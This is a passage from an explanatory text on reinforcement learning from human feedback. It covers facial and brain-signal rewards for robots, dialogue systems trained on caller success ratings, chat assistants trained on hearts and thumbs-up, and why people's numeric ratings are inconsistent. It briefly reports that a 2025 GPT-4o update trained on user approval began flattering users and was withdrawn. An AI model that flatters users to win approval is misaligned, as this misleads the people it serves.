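Both kinds of rating still require someone to take the time to give them. In *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) hoped that social cues such as smiles and attention would be an abundant source of reward for many robots. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* calls such cues implicit feedback and button presses explicit feedback. It reserves "intrinsic" for signals from the body, such as brain activity.

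The simplest way to turn facial expressions into numbers is to assign each one a fixed value, as Arakawa and colleagues did for their robot car. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study by Broekens that also added fixed values to a programmed reward. The robot learned significantly faster with the expressions than without, but the trainer had to wear nine stickers on their face to help the software recognize them.

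Li and colleagues tried to learn from ordinary people how facial expressions relate to reward. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 used key presses to train a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario while a camera filmed them. Some were told that their expressions would also train the agent, but only the key presses did, because reading faces accurately in real time in a busy museum was too difficult. The researchers later used the recordings of 498 visitors to train a network to predict from a person's face whether they were giving reward or punishment.

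The predictions were more accurate for visitors who had been told that their facial expressions mattered, apparently because they exaggerated them. Competition between trainers made the predictions more accurate still. In a simulation, an agent learned from the predicted feedback alone, though Li and colleagues expected a stronger prediction model to produce a much better agent. Facial expressions are appealing as feedback partly because people give them without effort, and exaggeration removes some of that appeal. People also react to much besides the agent, including other people in the room.

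Li and colleagues describe a tutoring robot that learned from facial expressions outside the laboratory. Gordon and others tested it with 34 preschool children over two months. Software estimated from each child's face how pleased and engaged the child was, and the robot's reward was a weighted sum of the two estimates. The robot learned to motivate different children in different ways. Li and colleagues also describe a method by Veeriah and others that learns to predict future reward from a user's face. It reduced the button presses needed for a grip-selection task, but the only user was well trained in making the right faces.

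### Brain signals

When a person notices a mistake, their own or someone else's, their brain produces an electrical signal called an error-related potential. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* describes a negative peak between 80 and 300 milliseconds after the event and a positive one between 200 and 500 milliseconds. Electrodes on the scalp can record the signal with precise timing, but they also pick up much other brain activity, so software filters the recording and then classifies each short segment as "error" or "no error".

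Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used the classifier's uncertainty instead of a yes-or-no answer:

reward = 1 − probability of an error signal

If the classifier estimates a 30% chance that the person noticed an error, the robot gets a reward of 0.7. Kim's program combined this reward with programmed ones, such as rewards for success and for avoiding collisions.

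For most of the 12 people in the data, the classifier was right 70% to 90% of the time. When mistakes are rare, most of the alarms from such a classifier can be false. If a robot makes 10 mistakes in 100 actions, a classifier that is right 80% of the time on both mistakes and correct actions detects 8 of the mistakes but also raises 18 false alarms. Averaged over many repetitions, correct actions still receive more reward than mistakes, and a learning algorithm can use that difference.

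A simulated arm had to pick up a can and move it past four obstacles. In the last third of training, it succeeded in 39% of test runs with brain signals, 0% with a programmed reward given only for success and collisions, and 54% with a detailed programmed reward for staying close to an ideal path. Kim calls the brain signals comparable to the detailed reward. Results varied widely from run to run, but the detailed reward was clearly ahead on average.

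The larger problem is that, during training, Kim replayed existing recordings of brain activity from people who had watched a different robot. Those people never saw the simulated arm, so their judgement could not determine which recordings accompanied which movements. The experiment is reasonable evidence that an agent can learn from a reward as noisy as decoded brain activity, but it cannot show that the arm learned how close to an obstacle people like it to go, which was the purpose of the method.

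The reward is also never negative. In a task that ends at the goal, an agent that maximizes the sum of future rewards would have a reason to delay finishing, as with any positive circuit. Kim's episodes always lasted 1,000 steps, so the agent could not gain reward by prolonging them.

### What replaced the live button

Pressing Nexi's remote trained one robot to do one thing, and only while Knox was present. The stacking sketches remained useful afterwards, because a network trained on them could score any recording, past or future. This is the main reason robot builders have moved from live buttons to reward models that learn from stored judgements. Such a model can score every frame, at whatever speed the robot acts, without a human trainer's boredom or delayed reactions.

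Another limit of scores is that they give the robot little information. In *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), trainers instead said in which direction an action should change, such as "more to the left". A network learned to predict these corrections, and its predictions guided the agent's exploration. In a simulated billiards game, the agent needed a fifth as many labels as with good-or-bad scores to achieve the same gain in speed. For a four-legged robot that had to walk to a goal without collisions, it needed just over a tenth as many. The trainers in these comparisons were programs that always knew the right direction, but the researchers also trained a walking policy with human feedback and ran it on a physical robot. Demonstrations needed even fewer labels in the walking task, 50 to 100 against 350 to 500 corrections, so scores are the least efficient of the three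 kinds of feedback when a person can show the robot what to do.

By 2026 the reward model was often a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text. It can score a video against a written description of the task, so the designer need not train a new model for each task. *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses such models to generate rewards while a robot learns. *RoboReward* (2026) provides training data and a test built from videos of real robots, with scores verified by people. Of the 22 models tested, the most accurate overall was an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained specifically to give rewards, and it beat much larger general-purpose models. Robots trained with more accurate reward models also performed better, both in simulation and in reality.

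*RoboReward* also reports that the leading general models were much less accurate with some robots and scenes than with others, and that even small errors in reward can noticeably affect what a robot learns. Cabi's annotators could correct such errors for one arm and one basket by sketching rewards for the episodes where the errors occurred. This is harder to do for a model meant to work with any robot, because the model's designers cannot watch every place it is used.

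People therefore now give their judgements at an earlier stage, by labelling, comparing or checking recordings. Many of the new models estimate progress, much as the sketches did, and *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) surveys them. Others use no numbers from people. Robometer (2026), for example, is a general-purpose reward model that learns from comparisons between recorded attempts. Where people still judge a robot during training, they often report only whether it succeeded, as in the peg-insertion task described earlier.

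Progress is hardest to estimate when something goes wrong. In a smooth demonstration, progress rises steadily, so a model that has seen little else may just learn to give later frames higher scores. If the robot drops a block halfway through the task, the score should fall, and rise again only when the robot recovers. A person with a reward button would recognise the error immediately. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (October 2026) introduces a benchmark for such cases.

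## Spoken dialogue systems that learn from user ratings

A caller to an information line can't press a reward button after every sentence the system speaks, so researchers who train such systems usually ask just once, at the end of the call, whether the caller got what they wanted. The system then has to learn from a single yes or no which of its replies helped.

### A telephone call as a learning problem

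Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues (2011), in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, trained a telephone service that helped people find restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge. In such a system, a speech recogniser turns the caller's words into text, and a decoder extracts a meaning such as "wants a pub". The policy, which is the only part that learns from reward, then chooses what kind of reply to give, such as asking which part of town the caller prefers, checking something the caller said, or recommending a place. Other programs put the reply into words and speak it.

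The system cannot observe what the caller wants, which is the most important part of the state. The speech recogniser in these trials also made about one error for every four or five words. The system therefore keeps a probability for each thing the caller might want, and the policy uses these probabilities, together called the belief, to choose a reply. Researchers call a Markov decision process with a hidden state "partially observable".

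Suppose the caller is equally likely to want Indian or Italian food. The recogniser outputs "Indian" 70% of the time when the caller says "Indian", and 20% when the caller says "Italian". After the recogniser outputs "Indian" once, the belief that the caller wants Indian food is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 78%. If the caller repeats the request and the recogniser outputs "Indian" again, the belief rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.04), or about 92%.

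Real systems track many such questions at once. The system in *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, 2013) had 25 concepts, such as area and type of food, each with between 3 and 150 possible values. It summarised its belief in 129 features, and its policy chose among 16 kinds of reply.

Both studies used the same reward, which became common in this field:

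total reward = 20 × success − number of turns

Success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and a turn is one utterance by the system and the caller's answer. A typical task in the 2011 trial was to find a pub that allowed children and had a television, and to get its address, phone number and postcode.

In a call on 29 May, early in the trial, the system recommended a pub with a television. The caller asked whether the pub allowed children, and the system replied with the phone number. Later the system twice asked whether it could help with anything else, and when the caller said goodbye, it asked them to confirm that they wanted a French restaurant. On 4 June, the system first suggested an unsuitable pub, then found one that met both conditions and gave all three details when the caller asked.

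| Call | Turns | Success | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May | 8 | no | 0 − 8 = −8 |
| 4 June | 4 | yes | 20 − 4 = 16 |

The agent cannot tell from the −8 which of the eight replies made the call fail. A TAMER trainer judges each action, so the agent can ignore later rewards. Here the success reward comes only at the end, so the agent has to take into account rewards through the end of the call, and the 2013 system used a discount factor of 1. Positive circuits are not a danger, because every extra turn subtracts 1 from the total reward.

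The reward of 20 for success and the penalty of 1 per turn also set a trade-off between accuracy and speed. An extra question increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 1/20, or 5 percentage points. When a call is going badly, the system can earn a higher expected reward by giving up. If it needs five more turns for a 10% chance of success, continuing adds an expected 2 points for success but subtracts 5 for the turns.

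### Who decides whether the call succeeded

The formula needs a success label, and researchers have obtained it in several ways. An influential early method came from AT&T, where Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, set out to compare dialogue systems that use different strategies. Each caller gets a scenario, such as finding an evening train from Torino to Milano. The researchers write down the correct values in advance, including the departure city and the train's time, and compare them with the values that the caller and the system actually exchanged. Some matches will happen by luck, so PARADISE corrects for chance:

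κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of values that match, and P(E) is the proportion expected to match by chance. In the paper's invented example, train system A gets 79.5% of the values right and system B gets 59%, with 7.9% expected by chance. That gives κ = 0.78 for A and 0.56 for B.

However, A checks everything it hears with a separate question, so its calls are long. PARADISE therefore subtracts the costs of the dialogue, c₁, c₂ and so on, such as the number of utterances or of repairs to misunderstandings:

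performance = α × N(κ) − w₁ × N(c₁) − w₂ × N(c₂) − …

N converts each measure to the number of standard deviations above or below its average, so that measures in different units can be compared. After each call, the user fills in a satisfaction survey, and a linear regression finds the weights α and w that best predict the answers.

With invented ratings from 16 users, Walker and colleagues got a weight of 0.40 for success and 0.78 for repairs. System A was 0.24 standard deviations above average on success but also 0.69 above average on repairs:

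performance of A = 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 ≈ −0.44

B scored +0.44, so these users would have preferred the less accurate system, but there were too few of them for the difference to be statistically significant.

Once researchers know the weights, they can predict satisfaction without further surveys, and some later used such predictions as a reward. Walker and colleagues warned against assuming that weights from one system or task would suit another. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), PARADISE also could not distinguish between groups of users. A more practical difficulty is that calculating κ requires the correct values, which ordinary callers do not provide in advance.

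The Cambridge researchers used simpler yes-or-no labels. For the objective label, a program checks whether the system provided everything in the assigned task. For the subjective label, the caller says whether the call succeeded. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the two disagree. The task is to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The system recommends a restaurant, and the caller gets the phone number and says goodbye, forgetting to ask for the address. The objective label is failure because the system never gave the address, but the subjective label is success because the caller got everything they asked for. Over three turns, the reward is −3 with the objective label and 17 with the subjective label.

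The system did nothing wrong in this call, but under the objective label it is penalized for the caller's lapse. The subjective label also has problems, because paid callers answer carelessly and real callers often hang up before they are asked the question.

### Training on live callers

Until about 2011, researchers rarely trained dialogue policies on people, because the usual algorithms needed around 100,000 dialogues. Instead, they wrote programs to simulate callers, but these took years of work and could behave differently from real callers.

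Gašić and colleagues reduced the number of calls needed for training with GP-Sarsa, an algorithm that estimates action values with a Gaussian process, the kind of model that predicted ratings of a robot's grasps in the last section. Because similar beliefs get similar values, the system can apply what it learns from one call to many situations. The policy uses the model's uncertainty to explore. At each turn, it draws a random value for each reply from the model's bell curve for that reply, then picks the reply with the highest value.

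Suppose one reply has an estimated value of 10 and another has 8, and the first estimate has a standard deviation of 1. If the second estimate's standard deviation is also 1, the policy picks the second reply about 8% of the time. If that standard deviation is 3, the policy picks the second reply about 26% of the time. The system therefore tries replies that might turn out well and mostly avoids those that have clearly failed, which matters when a real person is on the phone.

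In the 2011 trial, 252 people recruited through Mechanical Turk made 2,960 calls over 24 days. At the end of each call they pressed 1 if they believed they had completed their task and 0 if not. The policy began by choosing replies at random. After 680 calls, its caller-reported success rate did not differ significantly from that of a policy trained on the simulated caller.

The success rate then stopped improving, and slowly fell and rose in a cycle of about 1,500 calls. Around call 1,500, the callers' judgements also diverged from the objective measure, which they had matched until then. To investigate, Gašić and colleagues compared the two measures for three policies.

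| | Random policy | Policy learning from callers | Policy trained on simulated caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that callers judged successful | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Calls that completed the whole task | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Callers who pressed 1 after a complete task | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Callers who pressed 1 after an incomplete task | 26% | 57% | 68% |

Callers usually noticed a failure when the system behaved erratically, but most accepted an incomplete result when it sounded sensible. As the system improves, the reward therefore differs less between completed and incomplete tasks. Under the random policy, completing the task earned on average 20 × (0.80 − 0.26) = 10.8 more than not completing it. While the system was learning from callers, the difference was only 20 × (0.94 − 0.57) = 7.4.

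The virtual dog's trainers in an earlier experiment did the opposite, judging a mediocre step more harshly if the dog had behaved well before. But they rated single steps, while the callers rated whole conversations, whose general tone may have influenced them. The failures may also have differed, since a sensible system that failed may have left out only a postcode, perhaps because the caller never asked for it.

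In simulation, the system still learned well when it misunderstood up to half of what callers said, but did much worse when 30% of its rewards were wrong. Gašić and colleagues also retrained one policy on 1,952 of the recorded calls and another on only the 1,362 whose two labels agreed. The second policy did clearly better with simulated callers, despite having less data.

In 2013 they applied this filter during live training, discarding every call whose labels disagreed. That left 1,081 of the first 1,274 calls. Learning was now smooth, and for the first time a policy trained with people beat those trained on the simulator.

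| Training | Test calls | Calls judged successful | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 calls with people | 410 | 96.8% | 13.4 |
| 10,000 simulated calls | 400 | 93.5% | 12.5 |
| 100,000 simulated calls | 397 | 91.2% | 11.6 |

More simulated practice seems to have made the policy slightly worse, perhaps because it adapted to quirks of the simulator. The filter probably helped, but it doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the 2013 system also had a much richer belief and a better exploration rule. The success rates in the table are the callers' own judgements, which the earlier trial had shown to be lenient. The filter works only if researchers know the caller's task, so a public service could not use it.

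### Learning when to ask

Su and colleagues wanted a system that could learn from callers whose goals were unknown. Their system learns a policy and a reward predictor at the same time, and asks the caller for a rating only when the predicted reward is uncertain. They drew on Daniel and colleagues' work with the grasping robot.

The first problem is that calls vary in length, but the predictor needs an input of fixed size. For each turn, the program records 74 numbers that encode information such as the most likely meaning of what the caller said, the current beliefs, the system's reply and the turn number. A neural network reads the whole sequence forwards and backwards and produces 64 numbers for each turn. Averaging these across turns gives the call's embedding, a list of 64 numbers that describes the call. As with Deep TAMER's image encoder, the network is trained so that a second network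 can rebuild the input from the embedding. This training used 8,565 earlier calls and needed no ratings.

A Gaussian-process classifier then estimates the probability that the caller would call the dialogue a success. It calculates how similar two calls are from their embeddings, d and d′:

k(d, d′) = p² × exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + noise

where ‖d − d′‖ is the distance between them, l sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance, and p sets how far the scores may vary. The noise term allows for mistaken ratings. Without it, a careless 0 among several similar successful calls would pull the predictions for all calls like it sharply downwards. With it, the classifier can treat the odd rating as an error.

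For a new call, the classifier computes a score μ and the score's variance σ², and converts them to a probability:

probability of success = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Greater uncertainty pulls the probability towards one half. The system asks for a rating if the probability lies between 0.15 and 0.85. At the start it asked after every call, and it narrowed the range to these values over the first 50 calls. Some invented scores show the effect:

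| Score μ | Variance σ² | Probability of success | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.91 | counts a success |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.77 | asks the caller |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.57 | asks the caller |
| −1.5 | 0.2 | 0.09 | counts a failure |

The first two calls have the same score, but the second is unlike anything the classifier has seen, so the system asks.

Finally, GP-Sarsa updates the policy before the next call, using a reward of 20 for success minus the number of turns. The success label is the caller's answer if the system asked for one, and the classifier's prediction otherwise. Each answer also becomes a new training example for the classifier.

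Su and colleagues tested this on the Cambridge restaurant service with paid callers and compared it with three other sources of the success label. One system used the caller's answer to the question "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" Another used only calls whose subjective and objective labels agreed. The last used a neural network trained on 1,000 simulated calls to predict objective success. They trained three policies with each method.

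| Source of the success label | Success, calls 400–500 | Success, calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing labels only | 85.0% | not tested |
| Network trained on simulated calls | 89.0% | not tested |
| Caller's answer every time | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Classifier that asks when unsure | 91.7% | 90.9% |

Between calls 400 and 500, the three best methods were statistically indistinguishable. Over the next 350 calls, the system with the classifier did significantly better than the one that treated every rating as correct. The classifier system also needed far fewer ratings. Its three policies learned from 2,550 calls in total but asked for a rating after only 454 of them, or about 150 per policy. The system that used only agreeing labels had to make about 700 calls to get 500 usable ones.

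The system with fewer ratings did better than the one with a rating for every call. Su and colleagues suggest that the noise term explains this, since the classifier combines the ratings of many similar calls while the other system learns from each careless answer. The experiment did not test the noise term separately, but the explanation fits what the 2011 trial found about wrong rewards.

### The failures that the classifier missed

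The callers had also rated the 2,096 calls that the classifier labelled by itself, so Su and colleagues could check its labels. It labelled almost all of the 1,892 successes correctly, but it identified only 52% (about 106) of the 204 failures that callers had reported. The policy received a reward of 20 for each of the roughly 98 failures that the classifier missed.

One reason is that failures became rare as the policy improved, so the classifier had few examples of them and tended to predict success. Another may be that many failures looked like successes. When Su and colleagues plotted the embeddings of 650 calls, those that failed after more than 15 turns lay close together, but other failures were scattered among the successes.

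In the calls that the classifier labels by itself, a failure has a 48% chance of receiving the reward of 20, so it receives 9.6 on average, before the penalty for turns. Success is therefore worth only 10.4 more than failure, instead of 20. The policy still learns to favor success, but it will use fewer turns to achieve it. An extra question, which carries a penalty of 1, now increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 1/10.4, or 9.6 percentage points. If checking the caller's price range would raise the chance by 8 points, a policy trained on correct labels would learn to check, but this one would learn to skip the question.

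The calculation assumes that the classifier misses failures at random, but the real pattern is probably worse. If it detects failure in long, muddled calls but misses it in short, polite ones that left out what the caller needed, training will discourage the first kind much more than the second. More calls don't necessarily correct this, because the system asks for a rating only when the classifier's confidence is low, and it misclassifies these short calls with high confidence. Occasionally asking for a rating after a call that seemed to go well would help find these failures.

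### Rating the conversation as well as the result

Su and colleagues acknowledged that success may be too simple a measure for many commercial services. Seven of the eight researchers later worked on *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017), which argued that the reward should reflect the caller's view of the conversation, since the caller decides whether to call again.

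They used a measure called interaction quality. Experts read recorded dialogues and rate each turn from 1 (extremely unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied), according to how well the conversation has gone so far. Experts' ratings vary less than those of the callers themselves. The final rating, iq, replaces success in the reward:

total reward = 5 × (iq − 1) − number of turns

A rating of 5 gives the system a reward of 20, the same as success did, and a rating of 1 gives it nothing. Two calls that Ultes and colleagues count as successful show the difference between rewarding ratings and rewarding success. In one, the caller asked at the start for expensive European food. The system repeated its welcome message, then asked for the price range three times before it recommended a café. In the other, the system twice checked that the caller wanted international food but otherwise moved straight to a recommendation.

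| Call | Turns | Interaction quality | Reward for success | Reward for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | 7 | 1 | 13 | −7 |
| Smoother call | 6 | 4 | 14 | 9 |

The usual reward barely separates the two calls, while the new one separates them by 16.

Experts cannot rate every live call, so a program estimates the quality. It learned from 200 calls to a bus information line in which three experts had rated all 4,885 turns. Its inputs describe only how the conversation went, such as the speech recogniser's confidence, how often the recogniser rejected the caller's speech, and how often the system repeated a question. The program therefore needs no information about the topic of the call, such as buses or restaurants, and works for other services without new ratings.

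In simulations of several other services, policies trained on estimated quality succeeded about as often as policies trained on success, as long as the system understood the caller perfectly. When there were misunderstandings, the policies trained on estimated quality sometimes succeeded less often. In the Cambridge hotel task with a 15% error rate, for example, they completed 66% of the calls, compared with 79% for policies trained on success. This happens because the estimator's inputs are features such as repeated questions and rejected words. A conversation that moves smoothly towards the wrong hotel has neither, so it gets a high quality estimate.

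Ultes and colleagues then trained policies with real callers to the restaurant service. Success rates were about the same for both rewards, and callers reported slightly higher satisfaction under the quality reward. The estimated quality also rose, but that is weak evidence because the policy was trained to raise it. A third reward, the caller's own satisfaction on a six-point scale, did equally well on success and slightly better on satisfaction. If callers answer, asking them directly also seems to work for a task this simple.

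*Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (Ultes, 2020) found that the earlier estimator was less accurate than it had seemed, because its test data included parts of the dialogues it was trained on. When Ultes kept the training and test dialogues separate, its average accuracy across the five ratings fell from 55% to 44%. A new neural network reached 54%, compared with 69% for a human, and was within one point of the right rating 94% of the time. In a test with only simulated users and a 30% error rate, policies trained on the new estimates completed 82% of calls, about the same as policies trained on success (83%).

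A more accurate estimate of user satisfaction can also improve task success. *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* (Rojas-Barahona, 2021) derives reward from a network whose input is the words of the conversation, and reports a large improvement in task success.

### Hearts, thumbs and accepted edits

A modern chat assistant's policy is a language model, and its action is a whole response rather than a choice from a fixed list of 16 replies. Getting a reward from users is still much the same problem, and companies now have far more conversations to learn from.

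Meta has trained language models on the heart emoji that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a response. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later. This association was weaker for thumbs-up.

Users give a heart to only about one response in a thousand, so hearts are even rarer than the ratings Cobot received. Han and colleagues collected a million examples, selected so that 10% had a heart, and trained a reward predictor to estimate the probability of a heart from the response and up to ten earlier turns. They labelled every response without a heart as 0, which counts the lack of a heart as a negative rating, although most users who didn't give one were probably satisfied enough. This matters less for comparing two responses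 than it would for judging one, because neither response is likely to get a heart.

The predictor ranked whole models well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when real users tried each version.

Han and colleagues trained a new model using three combined reward predictors, weighted 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. The helpfulness and safety predictors learned from comparisons by paid annotators. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and training made the one with the highest reward more likely, while a penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

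Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users. Hearts became 9.7% more common with a weight of 0.1 and 28% more common with a weight of 0.3. The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 responses, but the number of prompts makes it statistically convincing.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company also combines several rewards, which measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these rewards shape the model. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.2 for approval, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness has a weight of 1, the second response gets the higher total when approval has a weight above 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down to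 the training of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people, a problem discussed in a later section. In an earlier post on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Some assistants can learn without asking for any rating. In 2011, Gašić and colleagues suggested looking at what callers did next, such as making a reservation or hanging up. Coding assistants can do this easily, because a programmer either keeps the suggested code or does not. Cursor, which makes such an assistant, trains its autocomplete model with a reward for suggestions that users accept and a penalty for those they don't. The sizes of the reward and penalty determine how likely acceptance should be before the model shows a suggestion. If the reward were 3 for an accepted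 suggestion, −1 for an ignored one and 0 for showing nothing, the model would gain on average by showing a suggestion whenever the chance of acceptance exceeded 25%.

Cursor's larger coding agent learns in a similar way from users' reactions to its work. In March 2026, Cursor described a process that converts billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from user interactions into rewards and can produce an updated model every five hours. Because the cycle is so short, the feedback concerns nearly the same policy that it is used to update. According to a summary by daily.dev, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

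Many new voice assistants are full-duplex, meaning that they listen and speak at the same time. They must also decide when to stop for an interruption, when to say "mm-hm" and how long to wait before answering. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a reward for the whole dialogue makes it hard to assign credit to such brief decisions. The restaurant service had the same difficulty with only a handful of replies per call, and a full-duplex system makes many more decisions. The paper also describes an attempt to learn from users' recorded speech by turning raw conversations into comparison feedback on a large scale.

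Other researchers train reward models to assess different aspects of a conversation separately. In *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) built one that gives an overall score and separate assessments of what the assistant said and when it said it. An assistant that gives a good answer but talks over the user can then get credit for the answer and a penalty for the timing. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) used feedback from AI models instead of users, with rewards for meaning, sound quality and consistent emotion. Training on one reward mainly improved what that reward measured, while training on all of them improved both meaning and how natural the speech sounded.

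*SDiaReward* (2026) introduces a reward model trained on pairs of spoken dialogues to pick the better one. It does this very accurately, but it scores some kinds of conversation higher than others, so the same score can indicate different quality in different settings.

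## Why people's numbers are hard to compare

Most of the methods so far add or average human rewards, which treats each number as a measurement, like a reading from an accurate thermometer. But two trainers often give the same behaviour different numbers, and one trainer who sees it twice may also give it different numbers.

### Order and distance

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values is meaningful. Places in a race are ordinal, because the winner may have finished a second or a minute ahead of the runner-up. On an interval scale, the distances between values are meaningful too, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same change as going from 20 to 30. Marks out of ten may not form an interval scale, even though they look like one, because a person may feel that the step from 3 to 5 is larger than the step from 5 to 7.

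When the results of its actions are uncertain, an agent needs to know how much better one result is than another. Suppose action A always gives a middling result, while action B gives the best result or a poor one with equal chance. Two people rate the three results.

| | Best | Middling | Poor | Expected score of A | Expected score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
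| Rater 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |

The raters agree on every ranking, but an agent trained by Rater 1 chooses B and an agent trained by Rater 2 chooses A. Rater 2 may be happier with a middling result than Rater 1 is. Or the two may feel the same but use the number 4 differently, in which case one of the agents is making a mistake. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Averaging the two raters' scores does not help either, because both actions then score 3.5.

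Doubling all of a rater's scores, or adding 1 to each, would not change the choice between A and B. If episodes vary in length, however, adding 1 to each score can change the choice, because a constant bonus at every step favours longer episodes.

### The same clips, rated twice

In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) measured how consistently individuals rate the same behavior. They filmed a robot arm in three successful and three failed attempts to press a green button, then cut the film into 100 three-second clips, each showing one movement. Participants saw the whole series twice in a row without being told it would repeat. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice the repetition.

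Ninety people recruited through Mechanical Turk rated all 200 clips. Half gave binary feedback, "good" or "bad", and the other half gave scalar feedback, a number from 0 to 10. The last column of the table shows how often someone would agree with themselves if they answered at random, with every answer equally likely.

| Feedback | What counts as agreement | Average self-agreement | Random answers |
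|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same answer | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | Same number | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 1 | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 2 | 77.7% | 40% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that scalar feedback is about as consistent as binary feedback if small mismatches are ignored. But their tolerance of 2 points is generous. Two whole-number scores picked at random from 7 to 10 would fall within it 88% of the time. Small mismatches can also matter, since changing one score by a single point reversed the agent's choice in the example above.

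Binary feedback was not very reliable either. If each label was equally and independently likely to be wrong, 76.3% agreement implies that people mislabelled about one clip in seven, even though the task was easy.

People's ratings also drifted between the two showings, with 74 of the 90 people changing their average rating by more than a twentieth of the scale, 48 of them upwards. The change was statistically significant for 27 of the 45 people who gave numbers and 15 of the 45 who gave binary labels. The robot's movements were identical both times, so the raters' standards must have shifted.

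Differences between people were larger still. On average, a person's pattern of scalar ratings differed significantly from those of 84% of the other scalar raters, while the figure for binary labels was 58%.

The order in which people see things can also affect their ratings. In a small study, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* found that participants gave the first robot they saw an average rating of 3.86 and the second 3.35. The wording of the question matters too, and people seem to agree more when it gives the number a defined meaning. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) compared general scores for a robot's demonstrations with estimates of how much of the task the robot had completed. For failed demonstrations, the standard deviation across participants was 28.3 for the scores and 15.6 for the progress estimates.

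### Adapting to each rater

Yu and colleagues' remedy is a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics). It sorts each person's ratings into a positive and a negative group by comparing each rating with that person's other ratings instead of a fixed cut-off. Each of the first 20 ratings counts as positive if it is above the person's average. After that, STEADY puts each new rating in whichever group leaves the two groups further apart. In simple cases, this distance is the difference between the groups' averages.

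Suppose a strict rater's positive group contains 8 and 9, their negative group contains 3 and 4, and they then give a 7. The group averages are 4.5 apart if the 7 joins the positive group and 3.8 apart if it joins the negative group. The 7 counts as praise because the first gap is larger. A generous rater has 9 and 10 in the positive group and 6 and 7 in the negative group. For this rater, the gaps are 2.2 and 2.8, so the same 7 counts as criticism.

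STEADY also weights each rating. A rating counts for more if it differs from its own group's average in the direction away from the other group, and for less if it differs in the direction towards the other group.

To test the STEADY filter, Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's feedback and ran it ten times on the real robot. They scored the runs with a programmed reward that could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on scalar feedback with STEADY scored on average 4.22 points higher than agents trained on binary labels, and 5.12 points higher than agents trained on the raw numbers minus 5. So without the filter, the numbers did no better than "good" and "bad", even though a finer scale can carry more information.

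Comparing each rating with the average of the last 20 should have coped best with drift, but it was the least successful method, possibly because a run of good moves raises the average, so a move that is merely good then counts as bad. STEADY's result needs to be tested on new data, because Yu and colleagues developed and evaluated it on the same recordings of one simple task.

### Asking which is better

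When people compare an agent's attempts instead of scoring them, they don't have to decide what a 7 means. Akrour and others had already trained agents by asking people to compare whole attempts at fairly simple tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to deep networks and used clips of one or two seconds. They chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

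The person sees two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they cannot compare them. A reward predictor gives every moment of each clip a reward, and R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns these totals into the probability that the person picks clip 1:

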